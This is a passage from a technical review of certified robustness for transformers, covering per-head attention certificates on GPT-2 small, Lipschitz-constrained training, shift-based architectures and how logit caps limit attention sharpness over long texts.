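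The solvers return approximate answers, and a bound that is slightly too low is not a certificate. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's value was below an output that the head could reach, by up to 0.00066. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to compute a corrected bound, which is valid however inaccurate that output is. He adds an allowance for rounding errors, which he calls generous but not a proof.

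### Three regimes

How easy a head is to certify depends on how far its logits can move and how many keys it has. With a score width of Δ, each attention weight stays within a factor of e^Δ of its value at the middle of the logit ranges. That factor is 1.22 for Δ = 0.2 and 3.1 for Δ = 1.12.

If the score width is small, the second-order certificate is accurate, because all its errors shrink with the square of the perturbation.

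If one key dominates, the score width does not matter. Ataei defines the margin as the lowest logit that the dominant key can have, minus the highest logit that any other key can have. With a margin of γ and n keys, the gap of his first-order certificate is at most

4(n − 1)e^(−γ) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ))

times the value radius, which is half the range of the values in the direction that the certificate measures. The dominant key always holds nearly all the weight, and the output stays close to its value. This certificate only needs sorting, and it took 1.4 seconds for a million keys once the ranges were known.

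Certification is difficult when the query moves, several keys compete and the score width is around 1 or more. Ataei tested artificial heads with three keys and measured the secant width. This is how far the logarithm of a weight can move, and it is at most twice the score width. The second-order certificate was 125 times tighter than the first-order one at a secant width of 0.05, six times tighter at 1, and only 1.6 times tighter at 8. He describes all methods as loose between 1 and 8. To tighten the bounds, he proposes splitting the range of a logit in half and certifying each half separately, which requires more solves.

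### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei ran the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token vector, including the query's, could move in any direction by up to a fixed fraction of its length, the relative radius. The movement takes place after layer normalization, so the results exclude any amplification earlier in the network. A case is one head on one sentence at one query position and radius. The relative gap is the gap divided by the distance the output can move, so a relative gap of 1 means that the certified bound is twice that distance.

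The table gives the median relative gaps when the query is the fifth token and attends to five keys.

| Relative radius | First-order certificate | CROWN | α-CROWN | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| 0.002 | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.005 | 0.233 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.269 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

When Ataei added query positions with 9 and 13 keys, the second-order gap at a radius of 0.01 rose to 0.135. At this radius, 94% of the cases lay in the loose band between secant widths of 1 and 8, and the certificate came within 10% of the range of motion in only 37% of them. It came within 10% in every case at radii of 0.001 and 0.002, but he tested those radii only with five keys.

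Only 2 of the 6,480 cases fell in the dominant-key regime, where the logit ranges can certify that one key dominates. An attention pattern can look concentrated on the actual input and still fail this test, because the margin must hold under the worst-case movement of every token.

For a case at radius 0.01, the median certificate located the worst output to within 3% of the spread of the values. This may be accurate enough to determine whether the output can change by a large part of that spread. The error of 13.5% matters more when estimating how much this particular perturbation can change the output, particularly if a proof has to add up such errors over many heads.

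The gaps in these experiments are measured to the best attack found, because the exact worst case is unknown when the query moves. Stronger attacks barely improved on these results. With a fixed query, where the exact worst case is known, the attack found it in all 2,880 cases, and the certificate's median gap was 0.022 at radius 0.01. Fixing the query makes a large difference because a moving query more than doubles the secant width.

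CROWN is looser because it bounds each operation separately, and the worst cases of different operations may be unable to occur together. For example, if x² + y² ≤ 1, each square is at most 1, so bounding the squares separately gives a bound of 2 on their sum. Adjusting the slopes cannot remove this loss. The median ratio of α-CROWN's gap to the certificate's changed by less than 0.1% between 20 and 500 rounds of adjustment.

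CROWN is much faster, however. It took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The second-order certificate with a moving query took a median of 22 seconds for 5 keys, 115 for 9 and 382 for 13, on four processor threads. At that speed, certifying all 144 heads at just the 13-key position of one sentence would take about 15 hours. Ataei describes a version whose size grows only linearly with the number of keys and proves that the same error bound holds for it, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

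Splitting the logit ranges recovers some of the lost accuracy. On one sentence at radius 0.01, 24 solves per head reduced the median relative gap from 0.087 to 0.020.

### What a logit cap can guarantee

By itself, a cap B guarantees only that the score width is at most 2B. For the soft-cap of 50 in Gemma 2 this is 100, and for a cosine head with g = 8 it is 16, both far above the widths at which certification becomes hard. To keep the width below 1.12 on every input, B would have to be below 0.56. Among 100 keys, a token with a logit of 0.56 would then receive at most

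e^1.12 / (e^1.12 + 99) = 3%

of the weight, even with all the others at −0.56. Equal attention would give it 1%. And staying below 1.12 only avoids the range of Ataei's hardness theorem. The secant width could still reach 2.24, inside the loose band on his artificial heads. Keeping the secant width below 1 on every input would require a B below 0.25, and the largest possible weight would be 1.6%.

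The dominant-key route requires large logits. For a head with 1,000 keys and a gap of at most 1% of the value radius, Ataei's rule requires a margin of log(4 × 999 × 100) = 12.9. The margin cannot exceed twice the cap B, so any cap below 6.45 rules this route out. A cap of 8 allows it in principle, but even if one key has cosine 1 with the query, every other key must have a cosine below −0.61. If the other cosines are near 0, the margin is about 8, and the bound on the gap is as large as the value radius.

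No cap can therefore both guarantee a small width and allow dominance. Soft-capping can even make an easy head hard to certify. For example, if two keys have raw logits of 100 and 500 that can each move by 50 in either direction, the margin is 300 and the head is trivial to certify. After soft-capping at 50, the first logit ranges from 38.1 to 49.8 and the second stays at almost exactly 50, so the margin is 0.2 and the score width is 11.7.

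Normalization helps by limiting how far the logits move. If the unit query and the unit key of a cosine head each move by at most 0.01, the logit moves by at most g × 0.02 in either direction. With g = 8 the score width is at most 0.32, well inside the accurate regime, whereas the cap of 8 on the logits would alone allow a width of 16. The bound grows in proportion to g. The formula that Henry and colleagues use to initialize g gives about 19.9 for sequences of 1,000 tokens, which makes a margin of 12.9 easier to reach but raises the bound on the width to about 0.8.

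The 0.32 is not directly comparable with GPT-2's median secant width of 2.65 at a relative radius of 0.01, because the two perturbations differ. In the cosine head, the 0.01 is a movement of the normalized query and key. In GPT-2, it is a movement of the whole token vector, relative to its length, before the head applies its query and key matrices. A GPT-2 head's query depends on only 64 of the token vector's 768 directions. If the query matrix scaled these 64 equally, a token pointing in a random direction would have a query only about 29% as long as the longest possible one. Moving the token by 1% of its length could then move the unit query by about 3.5%, and the same holds for the key. With g = 8, this would raise the bound on the score width from 0.32 to about 1.1, at the edge of the hard range. Trained matrices do not scale directions equally, which can make the movement larger.

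Running a verifier on a normalized head would show which estimate is closer to the truth, but no one appears to have published such a run on a model with QK normalization. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used ordinary dot products, as GPT-2 does. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also uses them, and bounds the products of query and key entries by planes. It describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage". The training method in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) enforces a proved bound on a whole transformer, but without QK normalization or soft-capping. Qi and colleagues normalize queries and keys, but their guarantee is a formula based on weight norms, not a bound for a particular input.

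Normalization would also give a verifier like CROWN another operation to bound. To normalize a query, the network computes its squared length, a sum of 64 squares. If the query moves by at most ρ in total, the squared movements of its entries add up to at most ρ². A method that bounds each square separately has to allow ρ² for every entry, or 64ρ² in all. Ataei's certificate avoids this kind of loss, but it assumes that each logit is a product of linear functions of the tokens, and normalization breaks that assumption. A verifier could instead enclose all possible unit queries and keys in small balls and certify the head over those balls. The resulting bound would be sound but would not fully capture the dependence between a token's key and its value.

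## From one head to a whole network

GPT-2 small passes each token vector through 12 attention layers and 12 feed-forward networks, and a certificate for its output has to account for all of them. Lipschitz bounds multiply from one layer to the next and add where the network adds two outputs. A residual connection computes x + f(x), so if f has Lipschitz constant L, the connection has a constant of at most 1 + L.

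With L = 2, 30 such steps have a bound of 3³⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁴. If the best answer leads by a margin of 1, this bound guarantees that the answer stays the same only for changes smaller than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Attention heads can have much larger constants. The head with g = 8 and a norm floor of 0.5 had a constant of 33, so 12 layers of such heads have a bound of 34¹², about 2 × 10¹⁸, excluding the feed-forward networks.

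Some networks reach the bound. If every block doubles its input, every step triples it, and 30 steps multiply it by 3³⁰. But if every block computes −2x, every step turns x into −x and distances don't change. The sum rule still gives 3³⁰ for this network, because a Lipschitz constant measures how far an output moves but not in which direction.

### Averaged connections and a larger divisor

Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, wanted to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. For this they needed to know how strongly each part of a network reacts to its input, and they replaced the residual sum with a weighted average:

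(N − 1)/N × x + 1/N × f(x),

where N is the number of residual connections. Each step now has a constant of at most 1 + (L − 1)/N. If L is 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1 at any depth. If L is 2 and N is 30, the bound falls from 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.033³⁰ = 2.7. For any depth it stays below e^(L − 1).

This bound is still exponential in L. With L = 33, it is about 3 billion for the 30 averaged steps. Averaging also does not help if the weights can grow freely, because a block that outputs (N − 1) × f(x) turns the average into (N − 1)/N × (x + f(x)), which is the ordinary residual sum up to a constant factor. Large and colleagues prove that the second derivatives of an averaged network, which determine how large a training step can safely be, do not grow with depth. However, they start training with weight matrices inside the necessary limits but do not keep them there, and a certificate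 for the trained model needs limits on the final weights.

They also changed the divisor in attention from the standard √h to h, where h is the number of entries in each query and key, to bring L itself down to 1. They measure vectors by their RMS. When queries and keys have an RMS of 1, dividing by √h allows logits up to √h, while dividing by h caps them at 1.

With this divisor, a logit moves by at most the movement of the query plus the movement of the key, provided neither vector has an RMS above 1. By the argument for one head, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most the same amount. If the values also have an RMS of at most 1, the output moves by at most the sum of the movements of the query, the key and the value. A change in one token can cause all three movements, so the design divides the head's output by 3. If the layer's matrices never increase the RMS,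 the attention layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, measured by the largest RMS change in any token.

The price is a logit cap of 1, too low for a head with 1,000 keys to focus on any one of them.

### Training with a limit on every matrix

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues combined these two changes with limits that hold throughout training. They removed pre-normalization, QK normalization and the soft cap on logits. They also replaced the feed-forward networks' squared ReLU, whose slope is unbounded, with GeLU, a smooth function, divided by its maximum slope of 1.1289.

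After every training step, they shrink any weight matrix that has grown past a chosen limit. This works well with the optimizer Muon, because the norm of each Muon update is at most about the learning rate, so a matrix can exceed its limit only slightly before the next correction. They compare several corrections:

- **Spectral normalization** rescales the whole matrix until its norm meets the limit, which also weakens the directions that were never too large.
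- **Spectral soft cap** acts mainly on the largest stretch factors. It replaces each factor x by y = x − αx³ and then by y + αy³. With α = 0.05, a factor of 1 becomes 0.993, while a factor of 0.2 barely changes. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, with Muon, a suitable α always keeps the norm below the limit.
- **Spectral hard cap** approximates a sharp cut-off at the limit.
- **Spectral hammer** resets only the single largest factor. If several factors grow in one step, the others can stay above the limit, so this method gives no guarantee.

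The norms here compare RMS values, so a matrix with norm 1 never increases a vector's RMS. With the norms known, a program can compute the bound for the finished network:

1. It bounds the RMS of the token vectors at every depth, starting from at most 1 for the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.
2. It bounds each block's constant. For a feed-forward network this comes from the product of its two matrix norms. For attention it also depends on the token size from step 1, because larger queries and keys make the logits move faster.
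3. It combines the blocks through the averaged residual connections.

The method worked well on small problems. On CIFAR-10, two small feed-forward networks with bounds of 15.2 and about 7,619 both classified about 45% of images correctly, and the one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. A three-block transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached a validation loss of 1.29 with a bound below 2. The public baseline has a loss of 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may not have been tuned carefully.

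They then scaled up to 145 million parameters on the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for training a model of GPT-2's size to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest number that appeared inside the network on one batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
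|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | Infinite | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| Limit 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| Limit 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 0.7 billion | 71 |
| Limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| Limit 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 0.7 billion | 103 |
| Limit 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
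| Same design, no limit | Infinite | Training diverged | 0.7 billion | – |

The baseline has an infinite bound despite its QK normalization, because Newhouse and colleagues do not count normalization layers as Lipschitz. A norm floor would make the bound finite but still very large. The constrained models have finite bounds without QK normalization. The diverging run in the last row suggests that the weight limits replaced the normalization layers in stabilizing training.

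The model with a bound of 10 predicts text much worse than the baseline. Its loss of 5.05 is equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely next tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matches the baseline's accuracy, but only after training on four times as much text. Its bound has no practical use, because with a margin of 1 it guarantees the answer only for changes of up to about 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

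The model multiplies its final scores by 8, so the bound would be 8 if the matrix norms were exactly 1. It is 10 probably because Newhouse and colleagues use a quick estimate of the norms, which leaves the matrices about 10% above their limit. Their formula for feed-forward networks also seems to contain a mistake. The model already divides GeLU by 1.1289, which keeps its slope at or below 1, yet the formula divides the product of the matrix norms by 1.1289 again. Without the second division, the bound of 10 would rise by 6 or 7%.

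Even a bound of 10 gives only small certificates for text, because the input and output are measured by RMS. With GPT-2's dimensions, the output has about 50,000 scores and each token vector has 768 entries, so the Euclidean bound is 10 × √(50,000/768), or about 81. A margin of 5 then guarantees the answer only while no token vector moves by more than 5/(81 × √2) = 0.04. Token vectors can be up to 27.7 long, and replacing a word usually moves its vector by a distance of that order.

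### Where the 264 zeros come from

Most of the exponent comes from step 1 of the calculation. When every norm is 16, each pair of attention and feed-forward blocks can multiply the size of the token vectors by up to 47. The network has 12 such pairs, so by the last attention layer the proof has to allow for vectors with an RMS of about 2 × 10¹⁸. The attention constant grows with the square of that size, because it enters once through the values and once through the queries or keys.

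Putting these norms into the published formulas gives about 10²⁷⁴, which is close to the reported 10²⁶⁴ on this scale. Token sizes contribute a factor of about 10²²¹. The same calculation with norms of 8 gives 10¹³⁷, against the reported 10¹³⁴ for spectral normalization. The exponent grows with the square of the depth because token size compounds from block to block and enters every attention layer.

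On the batch of 393,000 tokens, no number inside the model exceeded 160, so the bound is almost certainly loose. But the batch contains only ordinary text, and an attacker could look for inputs that drive the activations much higher. Newhouse and colleagues report attacks only on the small image networks, so their results don't show how sensitive the large transformer is.

QK normalization could remove this compounding. If a head normalizes its queries, keys and values with a norm floor, its constant no longer depends on how large the token vectors are. It depends instead on the inverse of the floor, and that factor can be large, as in an earlier design.

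### LipsFormer and its norm floor

Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer to train without a warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate slowly rises. The model normalizes queries, keys and values. It also replaces layer normalization with a step that subtracts a vector's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation, which avoids the instability of dividing by a number close to 0. It multiplies each block's output by a small learned factor before the residual connection adds it. Qi and colleagues prove that if this factor is 1 divided by the number of blocks, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any block.

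On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the small version of the design classified 83.5% of test images correctly, compared with 82.7% for the model it builds on. In shorter runs, training diverged when the design used ordinary dot products or when its residual factors started at 0.4 instead of 0.2.

As a certificate, though, LipsFormer's guarantee covers only the start of training, because training can raise the residual factors and the weight norms. Qi and colleagues note that one could restrict them to a fixed range. Newhouse and colleagues found that the official code sets the constant under the square root in the normalization to 0. This removes the norm floor, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

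Newhouse and colleagues set the constant to 10⁻⁶, which gives a floor of 0.001, and trained their own version on the speedrun task. It reached 30.1% accuracy with a bound of 10¹³⁰ at the end of training. They used the head dimension, 128, where the theorem uses the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the largest term would be 64 times as large in each attention layer, which would multiply the bound by about 10²² over 12 layers.

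A better proof would reduce the bound by more than that. At the paper's settings, the LipsFormer theorem gives one head a constant of about 390 million times the weight norm. The per-token argument gives 25,000 times the weight norm, regardless of the number of tokens. Over 12 layers, this would reduce the network's bound from 10¹³⁰ to roughly 10⁸⁰. The floor of 0.001 contributes a factor of 1,000 per layer, which accounts for 36 of the remaining 80 zeros.

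### Image classifiers that avoid attention

Researchers who want certificates of useful size have mostly left attention out. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) say in *LipNeXt* that they did so because attention lacks simple Lipschitz control. Their network instead mixes information between parts of an image with shifts, in which each patch passes a fixed portion of its numbers to its neighbours. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every distance. They also prove that, apart from a change of sign, shifts are the only distance-preserving convolutions that apply one filter to each channel and wrap the image around at its edges.

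The weight matrices in LipNeXt are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, and the nonlinear step replaces some entries with their absolute values. The blocks have no residual sum, so every step has a constant of 1 and the product stays at 1. A 10% overshoot in each of 32 layers would multiply the bound by 21, so the optimizer moves the matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices, and a correction after every pass through the training data removes the small errors that build up.

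A network with a constant of 1 gains certified accuracy from depth instead of losing it. On 400 ImageNet classes, with width fixed, the network correctly classified and certified at radius 1 22.4% of images with 8 layers, 26.9% with 64, and 26.8% with 128.

The largest LipNeXt models have 2 billion parameters. The radius is the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius, and the table shows their results on all of ImageNet.

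| Radius | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified | Best earlier model, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 = 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 37.6%, or 40.7% with synthetic training images |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The price is still high. The largest LipsFormer model classifies 84.6% of ImageNet correctly with 83 million parameters, but it has no useful certificate.

Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, also call tight Lipschitz bounds for transformers a significant challenge. Their model, which they describe as a vision transformer, replaces attention with a parameter-free shift whose Lipschitz constant is 1. They found that training for large certified margins restricts the weights of successive layers and acts as a strong regularizer, limiting how closely the model can fit its training data.

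Shifting has a drawback that matters more for text than for images. A shift moves values between the same positions whatever the input contains, so information reaches distant positions only through many layers. An attention head can take information directly from a word 500 positions earlier because that word matches the query. LipNeXt's results don't show that a language model could do without this ability.

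### Tighter bounds for networks with attention

A certificate for one particular text can use the token vector sizes that occur on that text, plus the small amount by which they can change, instead of allowing for vectors of size 10¹⁸. If 160 were a proved limit on the size of the token vectors everywhere near the text, the calculation for the model with norms of 16 would give about 10¹⁰⁶ instead of 10²⁷⁴, which is still too large to be useful. The remaining size comes from the matrix norms and from multiplying worst cases that need not occur together.

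The loss at the residual connections is avoidable in some networks. Brau and colleagues list a layer called CPL, which computes

x − 2 × Wᵀσ(Wx + b) / ‖W‖²,

where σ is ReLU. The part that CPL subtracts has a constant of up to 2, so the sum rule gives 3 for the layer and 3³⁰ for 30 of them. The true bound is 1, for one layer or for 30. As in the earlier example of x − φ(x), the subtracted part moves in the same direction as the input, so for a single number x − 2σ(x) has a slope between −1 and 1. LipSDP exploits this through quadratic constraints, and Newhouse and colleagues name that work as a way to tighten their bound in future.

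Attention doesn't fit this pattern as easily. The softmax satisfies a quadratic constraint, but the logits are products of queries and keys that both change with the input, and the values can have either sign. A head's output may therefore change in the same direction as a token or in the opposite direction, so no fixed inequality for the whole head guarantees that adding its output to the residual stream is harmless.

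So far, attempts at local bounds for transformers have covered only shallow networks. LoFAST, by Havens and colleagues, avoids the sum rule for the main part of a layer's sensitivity, but with five layers it certified none of the CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.1. A LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters certified 73.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.14. The two experiments may scale the images differently, and the LipNeXt model is far larger, but neither difference is likely to explain most of the gap.

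Ataei's semidefinite certificate handles the products inside attention directly, but only for one head at a time. Certifying the heads separately and adding up the results would bring back the sum rule's loss, because different heads may have different worst inputs. A joint problem for a whole layer would have to include every head and the residual stream, and the solver already takes minutes for a single head with 13 keys.

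## What a logit cap costs in sharpness of attention

Halving the scale g of a head with normalized queries and keys halves the attention-path term in its sensitivity constant. It also halves the largest logit spread the head can produce, which limits how much attention weight one token can get. This limit tightens as the text gets longer, because every additional key takes some of the weight.

### The dispersion lemma

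Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove the limit in a few lines. Suppose a query's n logits all lie between m and M, so that the spread is at most δ = M − m. At temperature τ, the numerator of the softmax is at most e^(M/τ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(m/τ). Therefore

weight of any key ≤ e^(M/τ) / (n × e^(m/τ)) = e^(δ/τ) / n.

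If the spread and the temperature stay fixed as the number of tokens n grows, the largest attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. With a spread of 8 at temperature 1, one token's weight can be at most e^8 ≈ 2,981 times another's, so no token among a million can get more than 0.3% of the weight.

For short texts the bound is loose and can even exceed 1, because it counts the favoured key in the denominator as if it had the lowest logit. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, uses the exact version. The favoured key has logit M and the other n − 1 keys have logit m, which gives

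largest possible weight = e^(δ/τ) / (e^(δ/τ) + n − 1).

A key can therefore get the weight p only if p/(1 − p) is at most e^(δ/τ)/(n − 1). Taking logarithms,

δ/τ ≥ ln((n − 1) p / (1 − p)).

A head with exactly this spread can reach p, so the inequality cannot be improved. The table gives the smallest sufficient spread at temperature 1.

| Number of keys | 50% on one key | 90% on one key | 99% on one key |
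|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required spread. These are minimums, because they assume that every other key has the lowest logit. The required spread is smaller if several relevant tokens share the weight. Among 1,000 keys, ten can together hold 90% of the weight with a spread of 6.8, while a single key needs 9.1. A logit cap of 1, which follows from dividing by h instead of √h, allows a spread of only 2. A head with this cap cannot give a token 90% of the weight even against a single competitor, because that takes a spread of ln 9, or about 2.2.

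### What this means for cosine heads

In a head with QK normalization, each logit is g times the cosine between the query and a key. If the matching key has cosine 1 and every unrelated key has cosine 0, the spread between their logits is g. Giving the matching key 90% of the weight then requires g = 9.1 for 1,000 keys and g = 16.0 for a million. If every unrelated key instead has cosine −1, the spread is 2g, and g only needs to be 4.6 and 8.0, respectively.

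A head can use this saving for some queries but not for every token it may have to find. Keys with cosine −1 to the same query all point in the same direction, so they get equal logits from every query. Suppose each of n keys has a query that should select it, and define that query's gap as its cosine with its own key minus its average cosine with the other keys. The average gap over the n queries is at most n/(n − 1), which follows from subtracting the mean from the queries and from the keys and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a long text, the average gap is therefore at most about 1, and g has to come close to the full 9.1 or 16.0.

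Without learned gains, RMS normalization caps the logits at 8 for heads whose queries and keys have 64 entries, and at 11.3 for heads where they have 128. The next table shows how much weight the matching key gets if all other keys have cosine 0 with the query.

| Number of keys | g = 8 | g = 11.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 89.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 45.0% |
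| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 7.6% |

If all other keys have logit 0, the matching key can keep 90% of the attention weight among up to 332 keys with g = 8, and among up to about 9,100 with g = 11.3. The smaller cap therefore restricts a model that reads whole documents, unless training raises the gains. Gemma 2's soft cap of 50 does not limit sharpness in practice, since it allows 90% of the weight on one key among as many as 6 × 10²⁰.

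### Dispersion without a cap

Veličković and colleagues prove that attention in any transformer with a finite vocabulary must disperse as the text grows, even without a logit cap, so one could object that the cap doesn't matter. The vectors of a finite vocabulary fit into a bounded region. A feed-forward network is continuous, so it maps a closed and bounded region to another one, and attention only takes averages, which stay within the convex hull of the vectors averaged. The queries and keys, and therefore the logits, stay within fixed limits however long the text is. By the lemma, every weight in a head that reads the whole text falls below any chosen ε once the text has more than e^(δ/τ)/ε tokens.

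Suppose a single-head network must name the largest item in a list that contains one large item and n − 1 copies of a smaller one. Once the large item's weight is too small to affect the result at the network's numerical precision, the network computes the same result as it would if the large item were missing. It must then give a wrong answer either for the list with the large item or for the list without it.

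The theorem is correct but doesn't give the text length at which dispersion begins, which depends largely on the logit cap. Emadi's norms imply an average logit bound of 16,600 for GPT-2 XL, which allows a spread of 33,200. At that spread, the lemma has no effect on texts shorter than e^33,200 tokens, a number with more than 14,000 digits. With g = 8 and unrelated keys at cosine 0, dispersion begins within a few hundred tokens.

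Trained heads may use only a small part of the range available to them, though. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to the first Gemma models, released in 2024, and measured the logit spread in every head. The average was 5.69 for the 2B model, with a range from 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 for the 7B model, with a range from 0.09 to 32.74. Among 4,000 keys, a spread of 5.69 limits any one key to 6.9% of the weight, and a key needs a spread of 10.5 to get 90%. A head with the average spread was therefore far from attending to a single token in this file. Logits bounded between −8 and 8 allow a spread of 16, which is enough for every head in the 2B model but not for the largest spread in the 7B model. One text and two models from 2024 are weak evidence of what newer models need for long documents.

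In a smaller experiment, the same group trained a single head to find the largest of up to 16 items and report its class, one of ten. Accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, barely better than guessing. Dispersion is one possible cause of the drop. Another is that the head gives the highest logit to the wrong item, and Veličković and colleagues warn that setting the temperature to zero would then make the answers worse.

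### Letting the scale grow with the text

The required spread grows like ln n, which suggests scaling the logits at the same rate. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) multiplies them by s × ln n, where n is the number of keys and each head learns its own s. If the highest logit before scaling exceeds the second highest by more than 1/s, the top key's weight approaches 1 as n grows. If all logits lie within 1/s of each other, that weight approaches 0. In a cosine head with unrelated keys at cosine 0, s therefore has to exceed 1 for the top key's weight to approach 1. Giving a key at cosine 1 a weight of 90% takes s = 1.32 for 1,000 keys and 1.16 for a million.

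Nakanishi trained two models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, one with standard softmax and one with SSMax. SSMax lowered the training loss by about 0.008. After briefly fine-tuning both models on question answering, he tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in longer texts. The standard model failed beyond short texts, while the SSMax model still retrieved the number reasonably well at about ten times the training length. Switching to SSMax only after training gave part of the benefit.

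The comparison probably makes SSMax look somewhat better than it is. To reach longer texts, Nakanishi increased a constant in the rotary position embeddings fiftyfold without retraining, which damaged the standard model even on short texts. The heads also used ordinary dot products, so the experiment doesn't directly test heads with capped logits.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive the same growth rate from a simplified head. Its tokens serve as queries, keys and values at once, and after normalization any two different tokens have the same cosine ρ. With a scale of γ ln n, the behaviour changes abruptly at

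γ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Below this value, each token attends almost evenly to all tokens, and without a residual connection all tokens collapse towards one direction in a single layer. Above it, each token attends only to itself and receives no information from the others. At the threshold, the logit spread is γ(1 − ρ) ln n = ln n, which is the table's value for a weight of 50%. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 tokens, the scale has to reach 13.8 instead of 6.9, because unrelated keys already have a cosine of 0.5 with the query. The transition stays at order ln n when the cosines vary within a fixed range below 1.

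*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the necessary scale depends on how many keys score close to the best one, so a factor of ln n is not always right. It defines N(t) as the number of keys, including the best key, whose unscaled logit lies within t of the highest. The critical scale is the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t. If 999 keys all trail the best by 1, the critical scale is ln 1,000 = 6.9. If nine of them trail by only 0.1, it rises to ln 10 / 0.1 = 23. At scales far below the critical one, the head cannot separate the best key from the others, and far above it, one key takes all the weight.

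Their tests on real models found scales growing both faster and slower than ln n. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens best with scales that grow like (ln n)² to (ln n)^2.5. In a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters that learned a separate scale for each context length, the scales grew more like the square root of ln n. Nakanishi had fitted ln n plus a constant to a similar experiment, while Hayase and Karakida allowed no constant, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

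The required scale can grow much faster when keys are random. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, place keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions and find a critical scale proportional to n^(2/(d−1)). As the text grows, more keys land close to the query by chance, so the head needs a larger scale to tell them apart. For d = 5 the scale grows like √n, so it is about 32 times as large for a million keys as for 1,000, whereas ln n only doubles. But the theorem holds the dimension fixed while n grows. In 64 dimensions, fewer than one random key in 10²³ has a cosine above 0.9 with a given query, so the formula describes real texts only if their keys occupy far fewer dimensions.

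### Adapting the temperature to the input

Length alone doesn't show whether a head is already sharp. Veličković and colleagues therefore compute the softmax once, measure the entropy H of the weights, and compute it again with the logits multiplied by

−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴,

or by 1 if the polynomial is smaller. They fitted it to cases in which the right item did not get the highest logit. In the task of finding the largest item, the method raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384, without any retraining.

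The polynomial never exceeds about 2.42, so the method raises a logit cap by at most that factor. The polynomial falls below 1 when the entropy exceeds about 5.9, which corresponds to even attention over about 380 tokens. The method therefore leaves the most dispersed heads unchanged, which may be one reason for the small gains on long lists. On a benchmark of 30 algorithms written out as text, Gemma 2B did better on nearly all of them with adaptive temperature, but only after fine-tuning with the method switched on. The exceptions included Heapsort and Bubble Sort, whose texts are long.

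Other methods learn the temperature from the tokens. *Learning to Focus* (2025) computes one temperature per layer and clips it to a fixed range, reporting that without clipping the temperature drifted and performance suffered. The clipping also puts a finite upper limit on the scale, which a proof can use. *TabICLv2* (2026), on a model for tabular data, describes a scheme with the scale c + b(ln n)^a, in which small networks compute a and b from the input. The factor b has no fixed upper limit, so a certificate would need one derived from the range of the inputs.

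### The price in sensitivity

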